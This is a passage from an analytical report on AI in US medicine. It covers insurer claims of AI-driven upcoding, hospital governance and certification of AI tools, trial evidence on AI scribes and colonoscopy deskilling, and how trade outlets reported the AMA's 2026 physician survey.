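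The insurers have since published larger totals. In March, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association estimated that the change had added $663 million to inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion to outpatient spending over the three years. In a September follow-up, it estimated the extra cost to its plans at $942 million for 2023 to 2025. *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026) quotes Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, who conceded that "there may be an element of correct coding there" but thought upcoding, or billing for more than the patient's condition justifies, more likely. According to *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), about 70% of the $942 million came from secondary diagnoses, some of which software can identify from a single lab result.

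Hospitals reject the accusation. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes the rise to an aging population, more chronic disease, changes in coding rules and simpler cases moving to outpatient clinics. It reports that the standard measure of how sick hospital patients are rose by about 5% between 2019 and 2024. These are good reasons to expect some increase everywhere, but they don't explain why anemia in new mothers tripled at some hospitals and barely changed at others.

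The hospital association points out that insurers have upcoded too, and cites an estimate that this contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to private Medicare plans. It also accuses some insurers of using automated tools to cut payments without reading the records. Both complaints may be fair, but neither is evidence about whether hospitals' own codes are right.

Companies that sell the tools have made the hospitals' case harder to argue by advertising extra revenue. Wennberg and colleagues cite one scribe vendor that promises $13,000 more per clinician each year and a coding vendor that promises a fivefold return. LaPointe (2026), in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, reported that billing companies blame the payment system rather than AI. They have a point, since a system that pays more for each extra diagnosis rewards finding more diagnoses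 by any method. In April, Axios reported that insurers and providers in a working group at the Peterson institute agreed that coding had become more intensive, particularly in 2025 as scribes spread.

Coding has risen, and at least one hospital system seems to have billed for many diagnoses that patients didn't have. Researchers don't yet know how much of the rise is due to AI, but they could find out by matching insurers' claims to the hospital association's survey, which records whether each hospital uses AI for billing codes. Even if all the new codes were correct, insurers would still be paying more for the same care.

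### Checks before and after installation

Before switching on a predictive tool, a hospital can run it on the records of its own past patients, compare the predictions with what happened, and check whether errors are more common for some groups of patients. After installation, the hospital can repeat the comparison to see whether accuracy has slipped. Chang and colleagues reported how many hospitals with predictive AI ran these checks in 2024.

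| Check | All or most models | Some or few models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Performance after installation | 58% | 20% | 18% |

Only 3% to 5% of hospitals reported doing no checks, but many more didn't know whether they did any. Respondents were supposed to be the people who knew most about their hospital's software, so some of the hospitals that didn't know probably don't check either. Three-quarters of hospitals named more than one group as accountable for evaluating predictive AI, most often a special committee (66%) or department heads (60%).

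These figures don't cover generative AI, whose output is harder to check. Hospitals learn within days whether a sepsis warning was right, but a visit note has no single correct version, so someone has to compare the draft with the visit, as doctors did in the UC Davis pilot.

Hospitals that check their tools most thoroughly seem to have been slower to adopt generative AI. Everson and colleagues looked at hospitals that used it in 2024 or planned to within a year. Those that ran all three checks on most of their predictive models were 12 percentage points less likely to be using it already than those that ran only one.

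Some health systems review tools more thoroughly when the risk is higher. Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI and data rules CIOs won’t leave behind in 2026* describes one that quickly reviews tools from familiar vendors and fully evaluates riskier ones. This saves time, but a familiar vendor's tool can still be inaccurate.

Doctors also need to know what to watch for once a tool is running. KLAS, a company that surveys clinicians about their software, found that AI made work in Epic more efficient but that 75% of clinicians lacked guidance on the AI (Pennic, 2026, *KLAS Arch Collaborative 2026 Report*). Most of the AMA's respondents had received some AI training, but a general course wouldn't teach a doctor how her own hospital's AI scribe tends to fail.

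### Joint Commission guidance and certification

The Joint Commission is an independent organization that inspects and accredits hospitals. In June 2025, it announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI, a nonprofit founded by clinicians, to write guidance on AI (Joint Commission, 2025). The first guidance, released in September, is not binding. It covers governance, privacy, data security, reporting of safety events, and checks for risk and bias (Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*).

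In June 2026, the coalition published more detailed playbooks and the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification. The playbooks explain how to set up an oversight committee, assess a tool's risks, and supervise outside vendors. To earn the certification, a hospital must meet standards on governance, data management, reducing risk and bias, monitoring, and training.

The Joint Commission's AI governance certification doesn't cover individual AI products or uses (Hooper Lundy & Bookman, *Joint Commission Launches AI Governance Certification for Health Care*, 2026). A certified hospital has a process for noticing if its AI scribe leaves medications out of notes, but a patient can't conclude from the certificate that the scribe includes them all.

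Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey health system, announced in July that it was the first to earn the certification. It said the review covered safety, oversight, privacy, transparency and staff training. The announcement begins with a list of key takeaways labeled "AI generated."

In its launch statement, quoted by 24x7, the Joint Commission said that one reason for the program was that more than 80% of physicians use AI in professional settings. That is the headline figure from the AMA's survey, and it includes the doctors who were unsure. Their uncertainty may be the best argument for better governance, since a hospital that oversees its AI well should at least be able to tell doctors what it has installed.

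### Whether doctors are driving the rollout

Trade coverage often presents doctors' use of AI and hospitals' purchases of it as one trend. Garewal begins with the AMA's 81% figure and then writes that institutional adoption "has followed the same curve". Garewal cites the survey of 120 health systems as evidence, but that is too little to establish a curve, let alone whether doctors or hospitals adopted AI first.

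Better data don't show that doctors led hospitals in adopting AI. The share of hospitals with generative AI in their EHR rose by about 30 points between mid-2024 and mid-2025, and the share of doctors naming a use of AI rose by 24 points between November 2024 and January 2026. Because these periods are so similar, either increase could have influenced the other, or neither may have had much effect on the other.

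Research summaries were the use that grew most in the AMA's survey. Doctors can get them without a hospital's help, and the hospital association's list of 16 uses doesn't include them, so much of the growth in the AMA's figures probably came from tools that doctors found for themselves. *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* was designed to study doctors' use of freely available AI that their hospital hasn't endorsed.

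Hospitals supply most of the other AI tools that doctors use. Of the hospitals that use AI to draft portal messages, 77% get it only from their EHR company, and doctors can't add features to a hospital's EHR on their own. In 2024, 49% of hospitals with Epic had generative AI in their EHRs, compared with 16% of those with Oracle and 14% of those with Meditech. The difference probably comes from what each company offered, since doctors at Epic hospitals are unlikely to be three times as interested in AI.

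Dyrda (2026) reported in *Health systems invest billions in AI but clinical leaders aren’t sold* that some chief medical and nursing officers at major systems believe investment in AI is outpacing strategic discipline. Their concern suggests that clinicians aren't the ones pushing for it.

Doctors' wishes may still have influenced the purchase of AI scribes, since far more of the AMA's respondents in 2024 were enthusiastic about AI for visit documentation than used it. Everson and colleagues suggest that hospitals adopted generative AI partly because they expected it to relieve burnout and let doctors see more patients. They also suggest that hospitals copy one another.

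## Trials and before-and-after studies of AI scribes and skill loss

Most doctors in the AMA's survey expected AI to ease burnout by taking over administrative work, and most feared that it would cause trainees to lose skills. Researchers have tested the first expectation much more thoroughly than the second. Two randomized trials and several large observational studies have examined AI scribes, while almost all the measurements of skill loss come from one procedure, colonoscopy.

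### The UCLA trial

The journal NEJM AI published both trials in late 2025. In the larger one, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac, Turner and colleagues randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians at UCLA, in 14 specialties, to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use another scribe called Nabla, or carry on as usual. The trial ran for two months, from November 2024 to January 2025.

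Time spent writing each note fell by 9.5% among Nabla users relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). Among DAX users it fell by 1.7%, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two products is about as large as its margin of error, so this is weak evidence that Nabla saves more time.

Physicians given a scribe used it in a minority of visits, 29.5% for Nabla and 33.5% for DAX. If Nabla made no difference to the notes physicians wrote without it, the average saving of 9.5% would mean a saving of about a third on the notes it drafted.

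Both groups with scribes also reported feeling better than the control group. Work exhaustion improved by 0.32 points for DAX users and 0.23 for Nabla users on a 0-to-4 scale, and task load improved by 39.9 and 31.7 points on a 0-to-400 scale. Nabla's confidence intervals on these two scales just include zero. Both groups gained nearly 3 points, about 7% of the range, on a broader 10-to-50 scale covering burnout, stress and working conditions.

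DAX users therefore reported at least as much relief as Nabla users while saving hardly any measurable time. The trial can't distinguish between two possible explanations. A scribe may make the work less tiring even when it takes as long, since correcting a draft may be easier than writing a note from memory. Or, because the physicians knew who had a scribe, those who liked having one may have given more positive answers.

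#### From a percentage to minutes per day

A 9.5% cut is hard to picture without knowing how long notes take. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, the hospital's press release, gives the averages. Nabla users went from 4 minutes 30 seconds per note to 3 minutes 49 seconds, and the control group from 4 minutes 22 seconds to 4 minutes 4 seconds. For a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, the calculation is:

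- Time on notes before the scribe: 20 × 4.5 minutes = 90 minutes a day
- Saving: 9.5% of 90 minutes ≈ 8.6 minutes a day

The confidence interval runs from under 2 minutes a day to more than 15. The unadjusted averages give a similar answer, because Nabla users sped up by 41 seconds a note and the control group by 18, and the difference of 23 seconds comes to just under 8 minutes over 20 visits. (The press release describes the reduction among Nabla users as "9.5% larger" than in the control group, which is a slip. It was more than twice as large.)

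### The Wisconsin trial

Afshar, Baumann and their colleagues randomly assigned 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin to three groups that started using Abridge, an AI scribe, six weeks apart (*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Clinicians who had not yet started served as the comparison for those who had. The participants were 48 physicians, 13 physician assistants and 5 nurse practitioners, all of whom had agreed to use the technology. The health system bought the licenses, and Abridge did not fund the trial.

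The trial measured its two main outcomes by survey. A combined score for exhaustion and disengagement from other people fell by 0.44 points on a 5-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.62), according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. Professional fulfillment rose by 0.14 points. The confidence interval for that rise just excludes zero, but the rise did not meet the stricter threshold the researchers had set because they were testing two outcomes.

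Clinicians spent about 22 fewer minutes a day (0.36 hours) on notes. Work outside working hours appeared to fall by half an hour a day, but when the researchers removed extreme values, the top 3% of observations, the fall shrank to about 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant. The time saved on notes barely changed in a similar check.

The 22 minutes saved in Wisconsin is more than twice the 8.6 minutes in the UCLA example. Much of the difference may come from how often clinicians used the scribe. The median in Wisconsin was 71% of notes, compared with a rate of 30% at UCLA. If savings are proportional to use, the Wisconsin clinicians would have saved about 9 minutes at UCLA's rate.

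### A before-and-after study of burnout

In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (2025), Olson, Meeker and colleagues surveyed clinicians at six health systems before and after they had used Abridge for 30 days in 2024. The study had no control group. Among the 186 clinicians in the burnout analysis, the share who were at least "beginning to burn out" fell from 51.9% to 38.8%, and the share with severe burnout fell from 18.4% to 12.2%.

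They also describe the result as 74% lower odds of burnout, which sounds like a much bigger change than it was. The share of clinicians with burnout fell by a quarter, and the odds calculated directly from the two percentages fell by about 41%. The 74% comes from a statistical model that estimates the change in odds for an individual clinician, which is usually larger than the change for the group as a whole.

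Participants estimated that they spent 0.9 fewer hours a week (10.8 fewer minutes per workday) writing notes after hours. The researchers did not check these estimates against EHR data.

#### Why studies like this tend to find larger effects

UCLA's control group, which had no scribe, was writing each note 18 seconds faster by the end of the trial, perhaps because of the season or because the participants knew someone was timing them. In a study of only the Nabla users, their full 41-second improvement would have looked like the scribe's effect. That would be a saving of nearly 14 minutes over 20 visits, but the comparison with the control group supports about 8.

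Relying on volunteers makes this problem worse. A doctor is most likely to sign up for a scribe when she is furthest behind on her notes, and an unusually bad month tends to be followed by a better one, with or without a scribe. Volunteers also tend to like new technology. In a randomized trial, the control group volunteered too, so both groups should recover from a bad month at about the same rate.

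People who give up on a tool may also be missing from the results. Of the 451 clinicians who joined Olson and colleagues' study, 272 completed both surveys. The other 40% may have been too busy or may have disliked the scribe. The Wisconsin researchers analyzed participants in the groups they were randomly assigned to and got 99.7% of their surveys back, so this bias could have had little effect on their results.

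The way the survey was conducted could also have contributed to the result. Abridge sent the survey at five of the six health systems, the answers were not anonymous, and the follow-up questions began "With Abridge". At least one author worked for Abridge, although two independent researchers did the statistics. Randomization doesn't fully solve this kind of problem, because participants in both trials knew whether they had a scribe when they rated their own exhaustion.

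Even so, the burnout result doesn't look inflated next to the trials. The average burnout score in the before-and-after study fell by 0.47 points on a 10-point scale, or about 5% of the scale. Exhaustion fell by 6% to 8% of the scale at UCLA and 11% in Wisconsin. The comparison is rough because the questionnaires differ. The 13-percentage-point fall in the *share* with burnout looks large partly because a small improvement can move many people across a cutoff. In the same simple before-and-after comparison, the share with high exhaustion in Wisconsin fell even further, from 56.1% to 35.4%.

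### Large studies from 2026

The largest of these studies, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, JAMA, April 2026), used EHR records from 8,581 clinicians at five academic health systems. Of these clinicians, 1,809 got access to a scribe between 2023 and 2025. The researchers measured how much adopters' time changed and subtracted the change among clinicians who did not have a scribe at the time. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any trend that affects everyone. It can't remove changes that happen only to adopters, such as a doctor reorganizing her clinic in the same month she gets a scribe, and at four of the five systems clinicians chose whether to adopt.

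Adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient time, a 10% cut. The percentage is about the same as for Nabla at UCLA, but the saving in minutes is nearly twice as large because these clinicians had been spending about 161 minutes on documentation, compared with 90 in the earlier example. Converting a percentage saving from one hospital into minutes at another requires knowing how long documentation takes there.

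The study also contains an exception to the rule about before-and-after comparisons. In the unadjusted figures, adopters' documentation time fell by about 7 minutes while everyone else's rose by about 7. Looking only at the adopters would have made the scribe seem less useful than it was. (The adopters' "after" period includes some months before they had a scribe, which accounts for part of this.)

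The table puts the results into minutes per day, using 20 visits a day for UCLA.

| Study | Compared with | Share of visits or notes with the scribe | Minutes saved per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA, DAX | Randomized control group | 34% | 1.5 (not significant) |
| UCLA, Nabla | Randomized control group | 30% | 8.6 |
| Wisconsin | Clinicians still waiting for the scribe | 71% (median) | 22 |
| Rotenstein and colleagues, all adopters | Clinicians without a scribe | Varied | 16 |
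| Rotenstein and colleagues, frequent users | Clinicians without a scribe | 50% or more | 27 |
| Olson and colleagues | The same clinicians beforehand | Not reported | 11, after hours only, by their own estimate |

Frequent users save the most time, and *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes the same pattern in earlier research. Doctors whose notes suit the software have more reason to keep using it, so the frequent users are partly the doctors it helps most. A hospital that required all its doctors to use the scribe therefore couldn't assume it would save each of them 27 minutes.

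#### Results outside the ordinary clinic

*Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* summarizes two emergency department studies that had opposite results but used different comparisons. In the first, physicians spent 4.3 minutes per adult patient in the notes section with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human scribe, who does most of the typing. In the second, documentation time per patient fell by 28% with an AI scribe compared with ordinary documentation. The second study has a selection problem, because physicians used the scribe in only 11% of eligible visits, mostly for less urgent cases, and a tenth of the users accounted for about 70% of those visits.

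The largest time saving comes from a simulation. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, documentation took up 36.3% of a simulated primary care visit without a scribe and 11.2% with one, a reduction of 69.1%. This may be a fair estimate of the time a scribe can save in a visit where it works well, but doctors in real clinics leave the scribe off for many visits and have other paperwork it doesn't help with.

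A meta-analysis published in August 2026, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, covered 13 studies of AI scribes and rated the evidence that they save time as low-certainty. Its prediction interval for burnout, the range in which another clinic's result would probably fall, included the possibility of no improvement. Most of the studies tested Abridge or DAX, and most used software from 2024 and 2025, so a hospital installing a scribe today would get a newer version than those tested.

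### Where the saved time went

As far as anyone has measured, little of the time saved came from work outside scheduled hours. In Rotenstein and colleagues' study, EHR time outside scheduled hours fell by 3.1 minutes per eight scheduled hours, too little to distinguish from zero. In Wisconsin, some of the ten participants interviewed afterward described working outside hours as "rare", but the EHR data don't show a significant fall once extreme values are excluded.

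Some of it went to seeing more patients. Adopters in the JAMA study had 0.49 more visits a week than expected, although weekly visits fell in both groups over the period, and fell less among adopters. The researchers estimated the extra revenue at $167 per clinician per month at Medicare rates. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) also found an increase in billed work among early adopters there, but couldn't tell whether doctors were providing more services or coding the same ones differently.

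epocrates suggested that doctors spent the time they saved on messages, test results and coordinating care. Doctors do most of that work in the EHR, though, and total EHR time fell by 13.4 minutes, nearly as much as the 16.0 minutes saved on documentation. Only two or three minutes, on the central estimates, could have gone to other tasks on the computer.

At 35 hours of patient care a week, the median in the AMA's survey, 13.4 minutes per eight hours comes to almost an hour a week. Half an extra visit would account for about 15 minutes of that if visits last half an hour, and the uncertain reduction in after-hours work would account for about 14. That leaves roughly half an hour a week unexplained, during the working day and away from the EHR.

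Doctors may have spent the time AI scribes saved them with patients. In Olson and colleagues' survey, the average rating for ability to give patients undivided attention rose from 6.5 to 8.6 out of 10, a much larger change than in burnout. Participants interviewed in Wisconsin also described focusing more on the patient. The time could equally have gone to talking with colleagues or running less late. None of these studies recorded how much participants rested.

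Employers can also use AI scribes to save money. Afshar and Baumann reported that after the trial, the University of Wisconsin's health system extended Abridge to 556 clinicians and cut the number using virtual scribes from 250 to 35, which reduced costs by $4.4 million.

### Errors in the notes

Both trials give less information about errors than the note audits described earlier. UCLA's physicians used a five-point scale to rate how often they saw clinically significant inaccuracies, and the averages of 2.7 and 2.8 correspond to "occasionally". The most common problems were omissions and wrong pronouns. Physicians reported one patient safety event, which was mild.

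That is a reassuringly small number for about 15,000 visits with a scribe. But if UCLA's drafts had contained potentially serious errors as often as the 5.3% that Taylor and colleagues found at UC Davis, there would have been about 800. Physicians may have corrected nearly all of them before signing, but some could have stayed in the record unnoticed, and the trial had no way to count those.

The Wisconsin team scored 7,966 notes, apparently using a language model. The notes averaged 4.4 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.6 for thoroughness. Their lowest average was 4.0, for bringing information together. These scores don't show whether the notes were better or worse than the ones clinicians write themselves.

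Professional coders rated how well the diagnosis codes used for billing matched the notes. Notes written with AI scored 6.9 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for notes written without it. This result is relevant to the insurers' complaint about AI and coding but doesn't settle it, since accurate codes can also raise costs.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of how well a doctor does this is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. AI can help by drawing a box around anything suspicious on the video screen.

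Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that installed such a system in late 2021. Afterward, the software turned on or off automatically depending on the date, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before installation and the three months after, when the same doctors were using AI on other days. All 19 doctors were experienced specialists.

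The adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. At these rates, doctors would miss adenomas in about one more patient out of every 17.

The researchers think doctors came to rely on the boxes and searched less carefully without them. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they used AI, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

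#### Objections

The clinics changed in other ways at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to take more patients off their waiting lists. Those patients may have differed from earlier ones in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for, especially since the reason for the colonoscopy was missing in 37% of cases.

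The results on days with AI also suggest that other factors affected detection. The detection rate on those days was 25.3%, lower than before the clinics had any AI. In an earlier trial, the same system had raised detection by about 20%, so if doctors had become careless only when the AI was off, the rate with it on should have been about 34%. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the heavier schedule hurt detection every day. Doctors may also have searched less carefully all the time, or AI may help less in ordinary practice than in trials.

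Budzyń and colleagues instead take the 25.3% as a sign that trials of AI for colonoscopy may exaggerate its benefit. In these trials, the same doctors often work both with and without AI. If using AI makes them worse without it, their unassisted results will be lower than those of doctors who had never used it, and AI will seem to help more than it does.

Much of the fall came from a few doctors. The detection rate for the five women in the study fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. The two clinics with the highest detection rates beforehand also fell the most. The researchers acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean. A group that does unusually well in one three-month period will probably do less well in the next.

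Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. The difference affects what a hospital should do, because a doctor can correct a habit faster than she can relearn a skill, though either change can lead her to miss adenomas. In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that doctors with AI shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They recommended regular practice with the AI switched off.

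The harm to patients is also uncertain. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per colonoscopy after AI was introduced (0.063) as before (0.062), and slightly more cancers (eight, compared with six before). These numbers are small, but they suggest that the missed growths were mostly less advanced.

In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues called their study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for proper trials. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, still found direct evidence of skill loss from medical AI only in that study.

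### Later studies, and trainees

In June 2026, a Norwegian team reported a trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). Seven of the doctors were relatively inexperienced, having done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies. Mori also co-wrote the Polish study.

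The Norwegians counted polyps of at least 5 millimeters instead of adenomas, so the table is best read across each row.

| Share of colonoscopies with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish specialists (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Experienced Norwegian doctors (polyps) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced Norwegian doctors (polyps) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

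AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. A gain appeared to remain afterward because the doctors with the lowest detection rates did few colonoscopies in the last phase. It disappeared once the researchers took into account who had done each one. Neither group got significantly worse.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had lost it altogether, so any bad habits they had formed may have faded. The Polish situation is more relevant to a hospital that keeps AI but occasionally has to work without it.

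The Norwegian results also do not rule out a real loss of skill. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends to a detection rate of about 23% after AI, a fall of five percentage points, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. For the less experienced doctors, an average of about 17 months passed between the first and last phases. They should have improved with practice in that time, which could have hidden some harm from AI. Three of these seven doctors also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

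Pedersen and colleagues also describe a study by Okumura and colleagues, which followed doctors for three years after AI was introduced and found that their detection without AI held steady. The study has the same problem with time.

#### Doctors who learned with AI

In the study closest to the AMA respondents' main fear, doctors trained with AI later did better without it than doctors trained without AI, the opposite of what the respondents expect. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three Polish doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI and three who had learned without it. All six then worked without AI, and the researchers looked at each doctor's first 1,000 colonoscopies. Those trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found sessile lesions,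 which are flatter and harder to see, more often (12.5% compared with 7.1%). The researchers think that frequent alerts during training taught these doctors to look more carefully.

The study compared only six doctors, so the 5.3-point difference in adenoma detection may reflect differences between individuals rather than training. The published confidence interval, 2.9 to 7.6 points, treats the 6,000 patients as the sample, although the question is about doctors. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%. If individual doctors typically differ from the average by about 5 points, the averages of two groups of three would typically differ by 5 × √(2/3), or about 4 points, even if training made no difference, so a gap of 5.3 points would not be unusual. The researchers also looked back at doctors who had already trained, and did not assign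 them to a method at random.

Finding polyps is also a narrow test of what doctors worry about. The software marks a spot on a screen, and the trainee can immediately look and learn what it detected. A student who asks a chatbot for a diagnosis may get the answer without seeing any of the steps. None of these studies tested that, or whether a doctor who has used a scribe for years can still write a good note, or remember her patients as well, without it.

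## How the findings were reported and what the AMA did next

Most people who read about the survey saw the AMA's March 12 press release or a trade article based on it, and most of those articles reported that 81% of doctors were using AI. Over the rest of 2026, the AMA adopted policies on AI, many of them about keeping physicians in charge of it, a subject that gets little coverage in the survey.

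### The chief executive's statement

In the press release, Whyte said that AI "has quickly become part of everyday medical practice". The AMA did not report how often doctors use AI at work, so its results can't confirm that use is "everyday". Doximity's survey from the same winter offers some support, since nearly half of its respondents used AI daily. Whyte also said that doctors see promise in AI for clinical decisions and administrative work, which fits the AMA survey well. The rest of the statement, including the demand that AI enhance physicians and not replace them, is AMA policy, and no published result shows how many doctors share it.

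Asked how AI could affect their wellbeing, 70% of the doctors who answered chose "offloading or replacing some clinical tasks". In the executive summary of its report, the AMA said seven in ten respondents saw opportunities for AI to automate "clinical and administrative tasks". In the press release, it shortened this to "tasks that contribute to work-related burnout", so readers couldn't tell that most respondents had chosen an option that mentioned replacing clinical tasks. Whyte's statement doesn't contradict the survey, because replacing a task is not the same as replacing a doctor.

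The change of wording affected the coverage. Pennic (2026) wrote in *AMA Survey*, an article for HIT Consultant, that 70% of doctors want AI to automate "tedious tasks" and are thrilled to outsource their charting. TechTarget kept the original wording about clinical tasks.

### What the trade press printed

The articles differed more in emphasis than in their figures. Pennic led with liability, and EMARKETER with loss of skills. AuntMinnie, which covers radiology, led with patients who use AI to read their own scans. The ASCO Post's *AMA Survey Finds Rapid Growth in Physician AI Adoption*, written for cancer doctors, described the survey's methods in more detail than most.

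| Outlet | Share using AI | How the outlet described them |
|---|---|---|
| Fierce Healthcare | 81% | "currently use the technology in a professional context" |
| The ASCO Post | 81% | "using AI in their practices" |
| HIT Consultant (Pennic) | 81% | "now use AI professionally" |
| EMARKETER | 81% | Physicians who report that their organization uses AI |
| TechTarget | 72% | "physicians using AI" |

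Some reporters who printed 81% had evidently looked beyond the press release. Fierce Healthcare reported that respondents could skip questions this time, and the ASCO Post gave the sample sizes of the earlier rounds (1,081 in 2023 and 1,183 in 2024). The press release includes neither detail. But the AMA's report opens with an executive summary in which over 80% of respondents "currently use AI", and a reporter on a deadline had little reason to suspect that a chart two pages later would split that figure into two parts.

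TechTarget gave 72% for 2026, 48% for 2024 and 38% for 2023, which are the shares of doctors who named a use. This is the better series, but TechTarget did not explain why its figure differed from everyone else's, so a reader who saw two articles on the same survey could reasonably have thought one was wrong.

TechTarget wrongly reported that 70% of medical students and residents were concerned about losing skills. The 70% is the share of practicing doctors who were concerned about students and residents losing skills. The AMA did not report what students and residents themselves thought.

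The ASCO Post wrote that most participants believe clear liability frameworks would strengthen trust in AI. That may be true, but the survey can't show it, because doctors ranked seven regulatory actions and even a doctor who thought none of them would help had to put one first.

Pennic exaggerated the most, writing that doctors are "terrified" of what happens when human brains stop practicing medicine and that they "firmly reject algorithmic self-diagnosis". But only 28% of the AMA's respondents were somewhat or very concerned about their own skills. More of them welcomed than rejected patients' use of AI to interpret new symptoms before a visit, which is about as close as the survey came to covering self-diagnosis.

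### Criticism and later use

No prominent physician, researcher or patient group seems to have publicly questioned the 81% figure, so the AMA had no criticism to answer. TechTarget's figure of 72% came closest to a correction, though TechTarget did not present it as one. The lack of criticism is not very surprising, because most doctors use AI by either figure and there are more interesting questions to debate about AI in medicine.

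The figure therefore kept circulating. JUCM's *AMA Doubles Down on Limits For Artificial Intelligence*, an article in an urgent care journal, gave as background to the AMA's new policies that 81% of physicians "reported using AI in their professional work". Garewal also cited the figure in an article on hospitals, as did the Joint Commission when it launched its certification program. The Joint Commission's use is probably the most official so far because, although it is a private body, Medicare accepts its accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets federal standards.

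In all three cases, 72% would have supported the same point. The difference matters more to anyone who turns the percentage into a number of people. The United States has roughly a million physicians, so a software company that estimated its market from the 81% would include about 90,000 who, going by the survey, didn't name any AI they use.

### What the AMA asked for in 2026

#### June: AI under a physician's direction

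On June 9 the AMA's House of Delegates, the assembly of physicians and medical students that votes on its policy, told the AMA's leaders to lobby for new rules on AI tools. Awesome Capital's *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026) reports that the rules would require tools to "be used at the direction of the treating physician" and to have auditable data showing they are safe and effective. In its announcement, the AMA called for AI to be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker.

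The delegates also dealt with insurers and medical records at the same meeting. Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026) reported that the AMA wants transparency and audits wherever AI affects coverage or care. The AMA also wants physicians with the right expertise to review insurers' coverage decisions. The policy on medical records is milder. AMA's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* reports that training is "highly recommended" before anyone uses AI in the medical record, and that it should cover the harm an AI-written document can do.

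Many states let nurse practitioners treat patients without a physician, and a law that took the resolution's phrase "treating physician" literally could stop them from using AI tools on their own authority. Many users are not physicians, including nearly 396,000 of the clinicians in OpenEvidence's records. The AMA has long lobbied to limit what other professions may do, so the effect may be intentional, though the wording may also just reflect that doctors wrote the resolution.

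#### August: the physician's role

The AMA wrote its August framework with the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), a nonprofit that promotes digital health technology. The two groups held a closed-door session in Washington on May 21, according to DiMe's event page, *Defining the Role of the Physician in the Digital and AI Era* (2026). They brought together people from medicine, health systems, government, technology and the patient community, according to the AMA's *Defining the physician’s role in the digital and AI era of medicine*.

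The framework is a statement of principles and does not ask for a particular law. Its governing principle is that the physician's role will keep changing but the profession's "enduring responsibilities" will not. The first of the five responsibilities is preserving trust through human connection, and Owens also lists clinical judgment and stewardship of the technology. The AMA wants the framework to serve as a common reference for education, technology design, payment and policy. Payment involves the most money of these, because insurers will have to decide what to pay for care that a doctor only supervised.

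A companion document, the AMA's *A Shared Roadmap for Defining the Physician's Role*, calls for patients to define what the technology should achieve, physicians to lead changes in clinical practice, and developers to build the tools.

It isn't always clear whether the AMA is making a forecast or a demand. Medical Economics' headline, *Physicians have 5 responsibilities that AI will not replace* (2026), reads like a forecast. The framework is easy to understand as a demand that physicians keep these responsibilities whatever AI can do. A forecast would need evidence about what AI will be able to do, which a survey of doctors could not provide.

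#### October: regulators, liability and AI agents

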